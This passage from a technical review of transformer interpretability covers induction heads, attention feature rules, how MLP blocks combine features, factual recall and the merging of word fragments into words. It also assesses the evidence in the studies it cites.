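In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, most heads composed little with one another, and virtual heads had only a small effect on the loss. The clear exception was key composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. A bug initially hid the fact that two of those second-layer heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

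### Induction heads, step by step

The second-layer heads in that model were *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. After "A B … A", they predict B. Suppose a story has already mentioned "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "Durs" (A) and "ley" (B), and the latest token is "Durs" again.

1. At the first "ley", a first-layer head attends to the token just before it and writes $W_{OV}^{1} x_A$ to the stream. The vector at "ley" now holds two pieces of information: the current token is "ley", and the previous token was "Durs".

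2. At the second "Durs", a second-layer head forms a query from the current token and compares it with the keys at earlier positions. Leaving out normalization and the factor $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score for the first "ley" is

$$x_A^\top W_{QK}^{2}\,(x_B + W_{OV}^{1} x_A) = x_A^\top W_{QK}^{2}\, x_B + x_A^\top \big(W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\big)\, x_A$$

The last term contains the matrix product for key composition, with A on both sides. If that product gives a high value whenever the two tokens are the same, the head attends to "ley" *because* "Durs" came before it.

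3. The second-layer head copies the token at that position. Its output, mostly $W_{OV}^{2} x_B$, raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

The induction head finds the position whose previous token was A and copies the token at that position, B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that one layer isn't enough for this method, because B's position and the second A initially share no information. "The previous token was A" is a compositional feature. One layer computes it using information from another position, and the next layer uses it to decide where to attend. The induction head is therefore the smallest complete example of the process that the compositional view describes.

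Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help. The heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the eigenvalues of the matrices for matching and copying. These should be mostly positive, since each matrix should relate a token to itself, and they were mostly positive for all the induction heads. The researchers had first noticed these heads because of their strong key composition, but heads with strong key composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, so the check isn't circular.

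### How closely larger models follow this account

Induction heads are easy to find in larger models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models, and the best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a measure of induction-like attention, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing that head impaired copying, but removing the MLP block in the same layer had a similar or larger effect. In Pythia-70m, removing the head changed the copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP block changed it by 2.16. Removing a whole MLP block is a much larger disturbance than removing one head, so this comparison doesn't show that the MLP block takes part in the matching.

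A more direct test of the link between layers is to remove the previous-token heads and see whether induction fails. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) did this in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. In Pythia, removing eight such heads reduced accuracy on synthetic induction from 4.05% to zero, while removing matched random heads raised it slightly to 4.40%. This supports the account, although 4% is a low starting point. In OLMo, accuracy fell from 1.00% to zero, but this is little evidence because removing random heads changed accuracy by 1.20 points.

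The two-step account of induction heads is incomplete even in a small model. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the account by replacing activations it treats as irrelevant. The post found that induction heads also use information from paths other than the previous-token heads and the embeddings, although only a few positions mattered. Barez and colleagues describe the mechanism as more complex in models with more layers and MLP blocks.

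The account also assumes that the second head attends only to exact matches. If A was followed by B three times and by C once, such a head would give B three quarters of its weight and C one quarter, in proportion to how often each followed A. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that with softer weights, the same two-layer circuit can do something closer to *smoothing* in older language models, which shift some probability to continuations that haven't appeared in the text. The proof is by construction, so it doesn't show what trained models use the circuit for.

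A model does not always need composition for a task that seems to require it. Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on sequences such as "John Mary John", where the right answer is the name that appears once, in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. GPT-2 small solves the natural-language version of this task with a circuit of several steps, but a single layer with two heads solved the toy version perfectly. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names, and the other wrote roughly the right name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name cancelled out when the outputs were added.

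A model with two layers of one head each, and about twice as many attention parameters, relied on composition. Adhikari removed the first layer's output separately from the second head's queries, keys and values, and accuracy fell by about 100%, 27% and 93% respectively. The values therefore mattered more than the keys, although the abstract says that the model composes mainly through queries and keys. Removing the output from the queries left accuracy near zero, which is worse than guessing between the two names, so the second head was probably making systematic errors, as it might when its input is unlike anything in training. The same task can therefore produce composition in one architecture and a plain sum in another.

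### Rules for what attention writes

One head can move many features, so an explanation in terms of heads may be too coarse. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and tried to explain each of its features in terms of the head's input. For the input, they used the dictionary directions $d_k$ of an existing SAE on the residual stream. Two numbers then determine whether an input feature $k$ at an earlier position affects an output feature:

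$$\text{attention score}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_{QK}\, d_k, \qquad \text{value score}(k) = u \cdot W_V d_k$$

Here $q$ is a feature at the destination, and $u$ is the vector the second SAE uses to detect the output feature. If both scores are high, they give a *skip-gram* rule. For example, one first-layer feature is active when "then" follows an earlier "If".

An *absence* rule arises when another feature attracts attention without supporting the output. For example, a feature for the ends of web addresses is active at "com" after "://", unless "twitter" also appears. The value score of "twitter" is almost zero (−0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://"), but its attention score is higher, so it reduces the attention weight on "://". Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably miss the effect of "twitter".

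Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules, such as one for a feature that tends to be stronger when "games" has appeared several times. A head's weighted average can reflect a count if the head also attends to a start-of-text token whose value is near zero. If that token and each copy of "games" have equal scores and everything else gets negligible weight, one copy receives half of the attention, two copies together receive two thirds, and three receive three quarters. The output grows with the count, but each additional copy adds less.

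They report that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules predicted them less accurately. The rules in later layers also refer to dictionary features, which themselves need explaining. The test was fairly easy because it compared the strongest activations with random texts in which the feature was inactive, so even a rule that is too broad would rarely be wrong.

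It is less clear how common absence rules are. The paper gives their share as over a quarter in the abstract, over a third of skip-gram features in the introduction, and a majority in the experiments, perhaps because these figures refer to different layers or sets of features. The criterion is also weak, since it requires only one feature out of 24,576 to have a higher attention score and a negative value score, and chance alone could produce many such features. A second experiment is more convincing. Friedman and colleagues put up to four copies of the distracting word before texts that activated first-layer features, and the average activation fell with each added copy.

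### Features spread across several heads

Friedman and colleagues treated each head separately, but a model may spread one feature's movement over several heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic's interpretability team, tried to find such features with *multitoken transcoders*. A transcoder is like an SAE, except that it learns to predict a block's output from its input. The multitoken version predicts an attention block's output at every position:

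$$\hat a_t = \sum_f d_f \sum_{i\le t} P^{f}_{t,i}\, z_f(x_i), \qquad P^{f} = c_{f,0}\, I + \sum_h c_{f,h}\, A^{h}$$

An encoder computes the strength $z_f(x_i)$ of each feature at the source position. The feature then moves to other positions according to its own mixture $P^f$ of the real heads' attention weights, and a decoder writes the direction $d_f$ at the destination. The identity matrix $I$ lets a feature stay at its source position.

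Many attention patterns made sense in a transcoder with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising inputs, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mostly on known induction heads and had similar mixtures of heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and its features were harder to interpret. This is good evidence that a single head is often the wrong unit of analysis.

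They also argue that features extend across layers. An SAE trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because both layers compute their value vectors from the same residual stream, which at layer 10 still contains much of the information it had at layer 4. A joint dictionary could halve the number of active features by representing that information once, even if the two layers used it for unrelated purposes.

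### Why a head attends where it does

Multitoken transcoders take the attention weights from the original model, so they can't explain how the model computes them, which is often the most important part to explain. For instance, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, most of the reasoning may go into choosing which option to attend to.

Jermyn and colleagues first tried to replace an attention layer with a wider one made of many simple heads, but the results were messy, probably because of training problems. They then tried to rebuild the attention scores from pairs of features, one for the query and one for the key. They struggled to get the normalized error down to 0.25 with few active pairs. About a thousand induction features contributed nearly all of the reconstructed scores, and the rest were mostly inactive or cancelled each other out. Some induction features were more abstract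 than the "A B … A" case and matched surnames or syllables beginning with C or K.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a singular value decomposition, which writes the score matrix as $W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$. Every attention score is then a sum of terms $\sigma_k (u_k\cdot x_t)(v_k\cdot x_i)$, up to the factor $\sqrt{d_h}$. When the relevant features are present in the text, a few of these terms make up most of the score. In Pythia, this pattern appeared during training and disappeared when the researchers rotated the directions at random but kept the values $\sigma_k$. A head's weights may therefore show which features guide its attention. However, explaining a score for a few chosen features is easier than rebuilding whole attention patterns on ordinary text, which Jermyn and colleagues had trouble doing.

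### Do values in deep layers need context?

In a standard transformer, the values come from the residual stream, so a head that attends to "dog" in "hot dog" can copy whatever earlier layers have added there, including the food feature. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, trained models in which some layers can't do this. They left the queries and keys unchanged but computed the values from the normalized token embedding alone. Their main tests used a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters, and they measured the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better:

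| Source of the values in the changed layers | Layers changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (standard attention) | none | 0.854 |
| First layer's values, reused | all 12 | 0.872 |
| First layer's values, reused | last 4 | 0.849 |
| Token embedding, separate matrix per layer, learned scale | every second layer | 0.849 |
| Token embedding, separate matrix per layer, learned scale | last 4 | 0.845 |
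| Residual stream plus token embedding, learned scales | last 4 | 0.845 |

Removing context from the values in the last four layers lowered the loss by about 1%, and adding it back gave no further improvement. Removing it from every layer by reusing the first layer's values made the model worse. Reusing those values also prevents each layer from selecting different information about a token, but the loss still rose when He and colleagues avoided this restriction by giving every layer its own table of token values. The earlier layers therefore seem to need context.

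At 780 million parameters, computing the values in the last third of the layers from the embedding lowered the loss from 0.722 to 0.719, but left the average score on 21 benchmarks almost unchanged (0.259 against 0.260). A learned table with a separate value vector for every vocabulary entry did better, with a loss of 0.714 and an average score of 0.272. He and colleagues suggest that the table helped because it needs less computation, which let the model train on more text within the same budget. The table is also more expressive, although they claim the two versions are equal. It can set each token's value freely, while the embedding version has to produce every value from a shared embedding with a single matrix. Some of the table's advantage may therefore come from its extra parameters.

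In these models, there is no value composition into the last third of the layers, so a head there that attends to "dog" can copy only information about "dog" in general. Only a head in the first two thirds of the layers can copy the food feature itself to a later word. The food feature can still affect where deep heads attend, through the queries and keys, and the prediction at its own position. Elhage and colleagues had speculated that virtual heads might matter more in larger models than in their two-layer one. This result counts against that for the deepest layers, at least in models of up to 780 million parameters.

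He and colleagues trained each version from scratch with the restriction in place, so the experiment shows what a model can do without. A standard model could still use context in its deep values, because nothing in its training discourages this. Testing that would require replacing the values in a trained model and measuring how much its predictions change.

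## How MLP layers turn combinations into new features

After attention copies information about "hot" to the position of "dog", an MLP block can turn the pair into a food feature because it applies a nonlinear function to the vector at that position.

### Why adding vectors can't produce "A and B"

Let $a$ be 1 if the previous token is "hot" and 0 if it isn't, and let $b$ be 1 if the current token is "dog" and 0 if it isn't. If the model stores these features along the directions $v_A$ and $v_B$, the stream contains $a\,v_A + b\,v_B$. A linear readout takes the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector $w$ and may add a constant $c$:

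$$f(a,b) = c + a\,(w\cdot v_A) + b\,(w\cdot v_B)$$

For any $w$ and $c$, $f(0,0)+f(1,1) = f(0,1)+f(1,0)$, because both sides contain $c$ twice and each of the other terms once. But "A and B" should be 1 for "hot dog" and 0 in the other three cases, which would make the left side 1 and the right side 0. So no linear readout can compute "A and B".

One neuron can, using the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$:

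| Text | $a$ | $b$ | $a+b-1$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | Best linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "big cat" | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| "hot cat" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "big dog" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "hot dog" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The last column shows the linear readout with the smallest squared error when all four cases are equally common. Its output is off by 0.25 in every case. The neuron's output is correct in all four cases, but only because each feature is either 0 or 1. If the "hot" feature had a strength of 2, the neuron would wrongly output 1 for "hot cat".

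The same equation gives a test for whether two features combine. A researcher switches each feature on and off at the input of a block, measures a later quantity $f$ in all four cases, and computes $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$. The result is 0 if the features' effects only add up, and 1 for the neuron in the table. Changing the prompt's words instead wouldn't isolate the MLP block, because attention and normalization are also nonlinear. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) used a related index that measures how the output falls when two halves of the input are blanked out. The index was 0.000 for a linear map, as it must be, and about 0.90 for a small two-layer network trained to imitate an MLP block.

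### Neurons that read one direction and write another

An MLP block is a sum over many such neurons. With $\sigma$ for the nonlinear function,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u \sigma(r_u \cdot x + c_u)\, w_u$$

Neuron $u$ *reads* the direction $r_u$, meaning its activation depends on the dot product of $r_u$ with the stream. It then *writes* the direction $w_u$ in proportion to that activation. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors, a neuron could build the food feature by reading $v_A + v_B$, with $c_u = -1$, and writing the food direction. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer. It uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, which would give 0.84 for "hot dog" and −0.16 for "big cat", so a real neuron computes "and" only approximately.

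Ferrando and colleagues trace the best-known interpretation of this formula to a 2021 paper by Geva, Schuster and others, which compared the MLP block to a *key-value memory*. The read directions are the keys, which detect patterns in the text, and the write directions are the values, which the block adds to the stream when their keys match. Unlike the keys and values in attention, these are fixed weights that don't depend on the prompt. In 2022, Geva and others interpreted the values by the output tokens they promote.

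The formula is true of any MLP, even one with random weights, so the account is informative only if the keys match recognizable patterns and the values promote something related to those patterns. The term "memory" can also be misleading, because the block outputs a weighted sum over all active neurons, possibly many, rather than looking up a single entry.

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that neurons are more likely than other hidden directions to be meaningful on their own, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. Without $\sigma$, a researcher could rotate the hidden layer arbitrarily and undo the rotation in the output weights, so no set of hidden directions would be special. Such a rotation changes the output when $\sigma$ is present.

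But they may not be the best units. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split a single weight matrix into tens of thousands of components. Each component has a direction it reads, a direction it writes and a gate that turns it on for certain inputs. To test components from an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B, they gave a language model five texts, four that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the one that doesn't. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 20%, the rate expected by chance, for components from an earlier method. This is good evidence that the components respond to recognizable patterns, but it comes from only one matrix.

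### Gated MLPs multiply two readings

Llama and many other current models use *gated* MLPs, in which each neuron reads two directions and multiplies the results:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u \sigma(r_u \cdot x)\,(q_u \cdot x)\, w_u$$

If $r_u$ reads "hot" and $q_u$ reads "dog", the neuron activates only when both are present, because a product is zero when either factor is zero. With SiLU, the function that Llama models use for $\sigma$, its activation at "hot dog" is 0.73. This neuron works without the constant −1, and a "hot" feature alone can't activate it, even at strength 2. But when both features are present, it is more sensitive to their strength, and doubling both makes its activation 4.8 times as large.

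### How far MLP blocks depart from linear maps

GELU and SiLU are nearly linear for large inputs, so a trained MLP block could in principle do little more than multiply by a single matrix. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) tested this in BERT, an encoder model from 2018, by fitting a linear map from each MLP block's inputs to its outputs. Fitted on almost 900,000 tokens, the maps left 30–60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

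The remaining 40–70% of what the blocks do may still involve combination. In the table above, the best linear readout explains two thirds of the variance of "A and B" even though it never gives the right value. If A and B were each independently present in only 1% of cases, the best readout would explain about 2%. The neuron is the same in both cases, so the percentage depends partly on how common its inputs are.

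Whipp made the same measurement on three small decoder models with 12 layers each. Depending on the block, the linear map explained 22–99.6% of the variance in GPT-2 small, 45–99% in Pythia-160m and 37–98% in llama-160m. Neighbouring blocks often differed greatly, and GPT-2 and Pythia had quite different profiles despite having the same width, depth and activation function. The highest values can mislead. In the GPT-2 block with 99.6%, almost all of the variance lies along one direction, and the linear map explained only 16% of the variance for the median output coordinate.

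For two blocks of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, the map explained just 4–7%. This is weak evidence that bigger models are less linear, because the fit evidently didn't carry over from the sample to new text. The map predicted the median output coordinate worse than guessing its average would, which the best linear map would never do on the data it was fitted to. Whipp treats the result as only a rough indication.

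Another approach is to replace an MLP block with its linear fit and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, found that replacing a single block other than the first in GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 1.6–12.3%. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) In Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9% for a middle layer to 513% for the first. These increases don't closely track the explained variance. In the first block of llama-160m, Whipp's linear map explained 96% of the variance, but replacing the block with it raised perplexity from about 41 to 117.

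Balogh concludes that most MLP computation is close to linear, partly because gated MLPs do well as language models even without an activation function. But those networks still multiply two readings, which is the operation needed for "A and B". Also, when only one block is replaced at a time, the others can still do the combining. When Balogh replaced 12 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 blocks at once, perplexity rose by 246%, and it was still 72% higher after further training. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports something similar for Mistral 7B when whole layers, including attention, are replaced. Replacing the last layer raised perplexity by 1.71 points, while replacing five layers in sequence raised it by 151 points.

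Balogh's measurements suggest that the nonlinear part of the MLP matters at relatively few positions. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP with the linear map increased the loss by a median of 0.003, but by 0.45 or more at the worst 5% of positions. The affected words varied between samples. Of 149 tokens that needed the full MLP in one sample of Wikipedia, only 47 also needed it in another. This is what one would expect if the need depends on a combination of the word and its context, though Balogh's classifiers could barely predict it from either.

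Whipp also asked whether products of features could explain what the linear map misses. Adding 16 learned products typically explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance, and never more than 13 points. Whipp takes this to mean that the rest is either of higher order or spread over many features. The second seems much more likely, at least in llama-160m, where each block multiplies 3,072 pairs of readings by design. Sixteen products would miss most of these even if every neuron computed a simple "A and B".

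### Recalling facts about a name

Factual recall is the most studied case of MLP blocks adding information that isn't in the prompt. For "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to produce "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 such prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. They describe three steps:

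1. At the last token of the subject ("Music"), early layers add many attributes of the subject to the stream. They call this *subject enrichment*.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention at the last position extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at the subject's last token by the unembedding matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with about 4% for the average embedding of the subject's tokens in GPT-2. Setting the updates of ten consecutive early MLP blocks to zero reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention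 reduced it by less than 30%.

This is fairly strong evidence that early MLP blocks supply words associated with the subject. It is weaker evidence that they supply facts, because a word can appear in an article without being a correct attribute of the subject. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that the unembedding matrix is only a rough guide to what intermediate layers contain. Removing ten blocks disturbs the model so much that the later layers may fail for other reasons.

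In the third step, which was less expected, at least one attention update at the last position had the right answer as its top token in 68% of prompts, compared with 31% for MLP updates. Before this step, the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the readout at the subject. MLP blocks therefore seem to make many associations available, and attention usually selects one.

A transformer can sometimes select the right answer without an "A and B" feature. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes factual recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the correct attribute. For example, if "Eiffel Tower" adds 2 to the scores of "Paris" and "France", and "is in the country of" adds 2 to those of "France" and "Spain", then "France" scores 4 and the others score 2. This gives "France" odds of about 7.4 to 1 over each of the others.

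Names are harder to classify with a sum. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. If the basketball score were a first-name term plus a surname term, the scores for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" would add up to the same total as the two players' scores, so at least one of the swapped names would look like a basketball player too. A model that stores facts about many athletes needs something closer to a logical AND of "Michael" and "Jordan".

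In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B looks up an athlete's sport. Attention first brings together the tokens of the athlete's name, as it does when the model joins word fragments. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, then turn the sum of those tokens into a linear representation of the sport. These layers were 86% accurate on a filtered set of athletes, so the team had found where the lookup happens. They also ruled out some simple hypotheses about how it works, but consider that they mostly failed to explain it.

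The study covered 1,500 athletes, so the layers had about 33 neurons for each, enough for a dedicated "Michael and Jordan" neuron. But the same layers also process all other text, and training can spread one fact over many neurons that each help with other facts. The facts are also largely arbitrary, since nothing about the name "Jordan" implies basketball. Even a complete explanation might therefore be little more than a long list of names and sports.

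*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a single MLP layer can map the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector to the right attribute. Its construction uses three neurons for every pair of subject and attribute, or 300,000 for 1,000 subjects and 100 attributes. An MLP can therefore store facts as combinations, but a trained model would have to do so with far fewer neurons.

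It is also unclear whether a distinct "Michael Jordan" feature has to exist. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) separates combining "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the person from recalling what goes with that feature, such as basketball. One neuron could do both by reading the two name tokens and writing "basketball" directly, in which case the residual stream would contain the sport but no separate feature for the person.

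### How later work changed the account of recall

The role of early MLP blocks varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that blocking them impaired recall more than blocking early attention did in GPT models and Llama 3.1-8B, but less in most Qwen models and in Llama 3.2-3B. This doesn't show that the latter models recall facts mainly in their attention blocks, as the paper infers. If attention can't carry information from "Michael" to "Jordan", the MLP blocks can't combine the two names, and recall would fail even if the MLP blocks stored every fact.

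In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a subject has to pass through before the model can answer. They used 2,000 prompts per model for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In the layers outside this set, they replaced the activations at the subject with those from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel, and checked that the answer stayed the same.

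On average, the subject needed about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. Nearly all of Llama's were among the first few layers. Only a third of Llama's sets skipped a layer, compared with 79% of Qwen's, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better. In about 80% of cases in both models, the search also found a second set of layers, usually deeper, that was enough to produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the models may never normally use these alternatives.

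Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". Their results are evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in a single layer. The results are weaker evidence about MLP blocks, because the experiments replaced whole layers, and some of the layers a subject needs might only be assembling its name.

### Why credit for a combination has no unique division

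If the food feature needs both "hot" and "dog", there is no single correct answer to how much of it comes from each. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ at "hot dog", where the output is 1, common methods disagree:

| Method | Credit for "hot" | Credit for "dog" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature and measure the drop | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Add "hot" first, then "dog" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add "dog" first, then "hot" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
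| Average over both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiply each feature by its gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The average over all orders is called the *Shapley value*, and the shares always add up to the total change. But the split is equal only because both orders are weighted equally. In a transformer, the embedding of "dog" is in the residual stream before attention adds anything about "hot", so someone could reasonably count only that order and give "hot" all the credit.

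Redundancy causes the opposite problem. Suppose either of two layers can supply an attribute on its own, as with a neuron that computes $\min(1, a+b)$. Removing just one changes nothing, so each gets a credit of 0, even though removing both would eliminate the attribute. If the second set of layers that Hochman and colleagues found can take over when the first fails, removing layers one at a time will understate their importance.

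The same difficulty arises when the final vector is written as a sum of updates. The update from the MLP block that wrote the food vector contains all of it, while the attention update that brought in "hot" contains none. Mickus and colleagues write BERT's output as this kind of sum, and they point out that the terms aren't independent and that the sum doesn't fully disentangle the computations. If a researcher removed the attention update at "dog", the MLP block would no longer write the food vector, so two terms of the sum would change.

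## A worked case: how word fragments become a word

Llama 2's tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits many others into fragments that mean nothing by themselves. It splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so the model starts with four embeddings that have little to do with the word's meaning. Early layers combine such fragments into a representation of the whole word, a process called *detokenization*.

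Combining word fragments into a word is the best-tested case of a model building a feature from simpler ones, partly because researchers have something to compare the result with. Llama 2's vocabulary contains "poor" as well as "po" and "or", so a researcher can enter the word whole or in two pieces and compare the resulting vectors. For the split word, they use the vector at the last fragment, because only that position has access to all the other fragments. The food feature at "hot dog" is harder to test because nobody knows in advance what it should look like.

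### Whole words at the last fragment

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are normally one token, split them at random into two to five fragments, and put each split word back into its Wikipedia text. At every layer of Llama 2-7B, they compared the residual stream at the last fragment with the input embeddings of the whole vocabulary. The nearest embedding was the intact word's in more than 80% of cases at layer 15, the highest rate of any layer. For misspelled words, the rate peaked at about 40%.

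Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last fragment's vector into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5–7, the model wrote out the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of words, no layer's vector worked. A single vector therefore often contains enough information to reproduce the whole word. Whether the fragments have merged by layer 5 is less clear, because the inserted vector passes through all the layers again, and they could finish the merging. The model might also be able to write "unhappiness" from a vector that merely listed "un", "h" and "appiness" in order.

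Another of their experiments suggests that the model does more than list fragments. They made nonwords by shuffling the fragments of 10,000 real words, keeping typical endings at the end. A simple classifier told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the last fragment's vector at layer 13, but only 61% using the vector of the fragment before it.

To find out where the word comes from, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for MLP updates that matched the embedding of the intact word. When they removed only those updates, in about 5% of the layers, the share of words they could read from the stream fell from 85% to 18%. This test is partly circular, since removing vectors that point towards a word's embedding will make the stream point less towards it. A more convincing test used capital cities. When they split country names in two, the model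 still named the capital 88% of the time. Removing random MLP updates lowered this to 74%, and removing the updates that matched the country lowered it to 41%.

They also found that the last fragment of a two-fragment word attends strongly to the first fragment in the first two or three layers and little after that. They propose that attention gathers the fragments and the MLP blocks then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon".

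### Token erasure

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a different sign of this process. They trained linear classifiers on Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B to predict the token at a position, and the tokens just before it, from the vector at that position. In the early layers, accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a multi-token word or name, but not at other tokens. They call this drop *token erasure*. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the classifiers would become less accurate at predicting both "Star" and "Wars".

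If the name is accurate, the model discards the fragments once it has built a word from them. But a linear classifier can also fail because the information has moved to other directions, and these classifiers were trained mostly on ordinary tokens. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, models could often write out all the fragments from the last one's vector, perhaps by working back from the word's identity, so the fragments are not lost beyond recovery.

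Feucht and colleagues also used erasure to score token sequences and find a model's hidden vocabulary. The score averages how much the classifiers' probabilities for the right tokens fall between layers 1 and 9. Drops for tokens inside the sequence raise the score, and drops for tokens before it lower it. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2-7B. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but they covered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. So although erasure is clear on average, it is a poor way to detect individual words.

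### What the weights show without any text

The first attention layer of GPT-2 reads only token embeddings and position embeddings, so its scores split into separate terms. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used this to study the smallest GPT-2 without running it. Leaving out normalization, and with $e$ for a token's embedding and $p$ for its position's, the score from position $t$ to position $i$ is

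$$s_{t,i} = e_t^\top W_{QK}\, e_i + p_t^\top W_{QK}\, p_i + \text{mixed and bias terms}$$

The first term depends only on the two tokens. Kamoda and colleagues computed it for all 50,257 vocabulary entries, with "iens" as the current token. In head 7, "sap" had the highest value and "Al" the second highest, which would make "sapiens" and "Aliens". Head 7 averaged 0.88 on a measure of how well this term picks out the tokens that commonly come before the current one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The terms that depend on position favour nearby tokens.

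So the weights already direct this head towards fragments that are close and likely to belong to the same word. This explains where the head attends but not what it writes. Kamoda and colleagues also acknowledge that a model should do this only for fragments, and that they haven't found what switches it off for whole words.

### A score for success

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tried to identify which blocks combine word fragments into a word and what passes between those blocks. Their main experiments use Llama 2-7B and 8,933 words that its tokenizer treats as single tokens. They split each word into two fragments and gave the model the fragments with no surrounding text. They count layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the second of the model's 32.

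Their measure of success is *canonicity*, the cosine similarity between the stream at the last fragment and the stream at the intact word, both at layer 30:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(x^{\text{split}}_{30},\; x^{\text{whole}}_{30}\big)$$

They chose layer 30 rather than the final layer because the final layer reshapes the stream to predict the next token. Canonicity correlates fairly well with the model's behaviour. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

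The model sometimes recognizes a word from an arbitrary split but not from one that follows the word's structure. Given "ad" + "vanced", it makes almost the same predictions as for the intact word "advanced". Given "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". "Sh" + "own" scores 0.96, but "show" + "n" scores only 0.29. Busigin and Pinter picked these examples for their large gaps, but the examples still count against the idea that the model builds words from their meaningful parts. One possible reason for the gaps is that "vanced" alone almost identifies the word, while "d" does little to narrow it down.

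### From "po" and "or" to "poor"

That can't be the whole explanation, because "po" + "or" scores 0.91 and "err" + "or" only 0.48, although both end in the same fragment. Busigin and Pinter collected thousands of such pairs, each made up of a successful split and a failed split that share either their first or last fragment. They then used *activation patching*, copying an internal activation from one run of the model into another to see what changes. They copied one block's update at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one.

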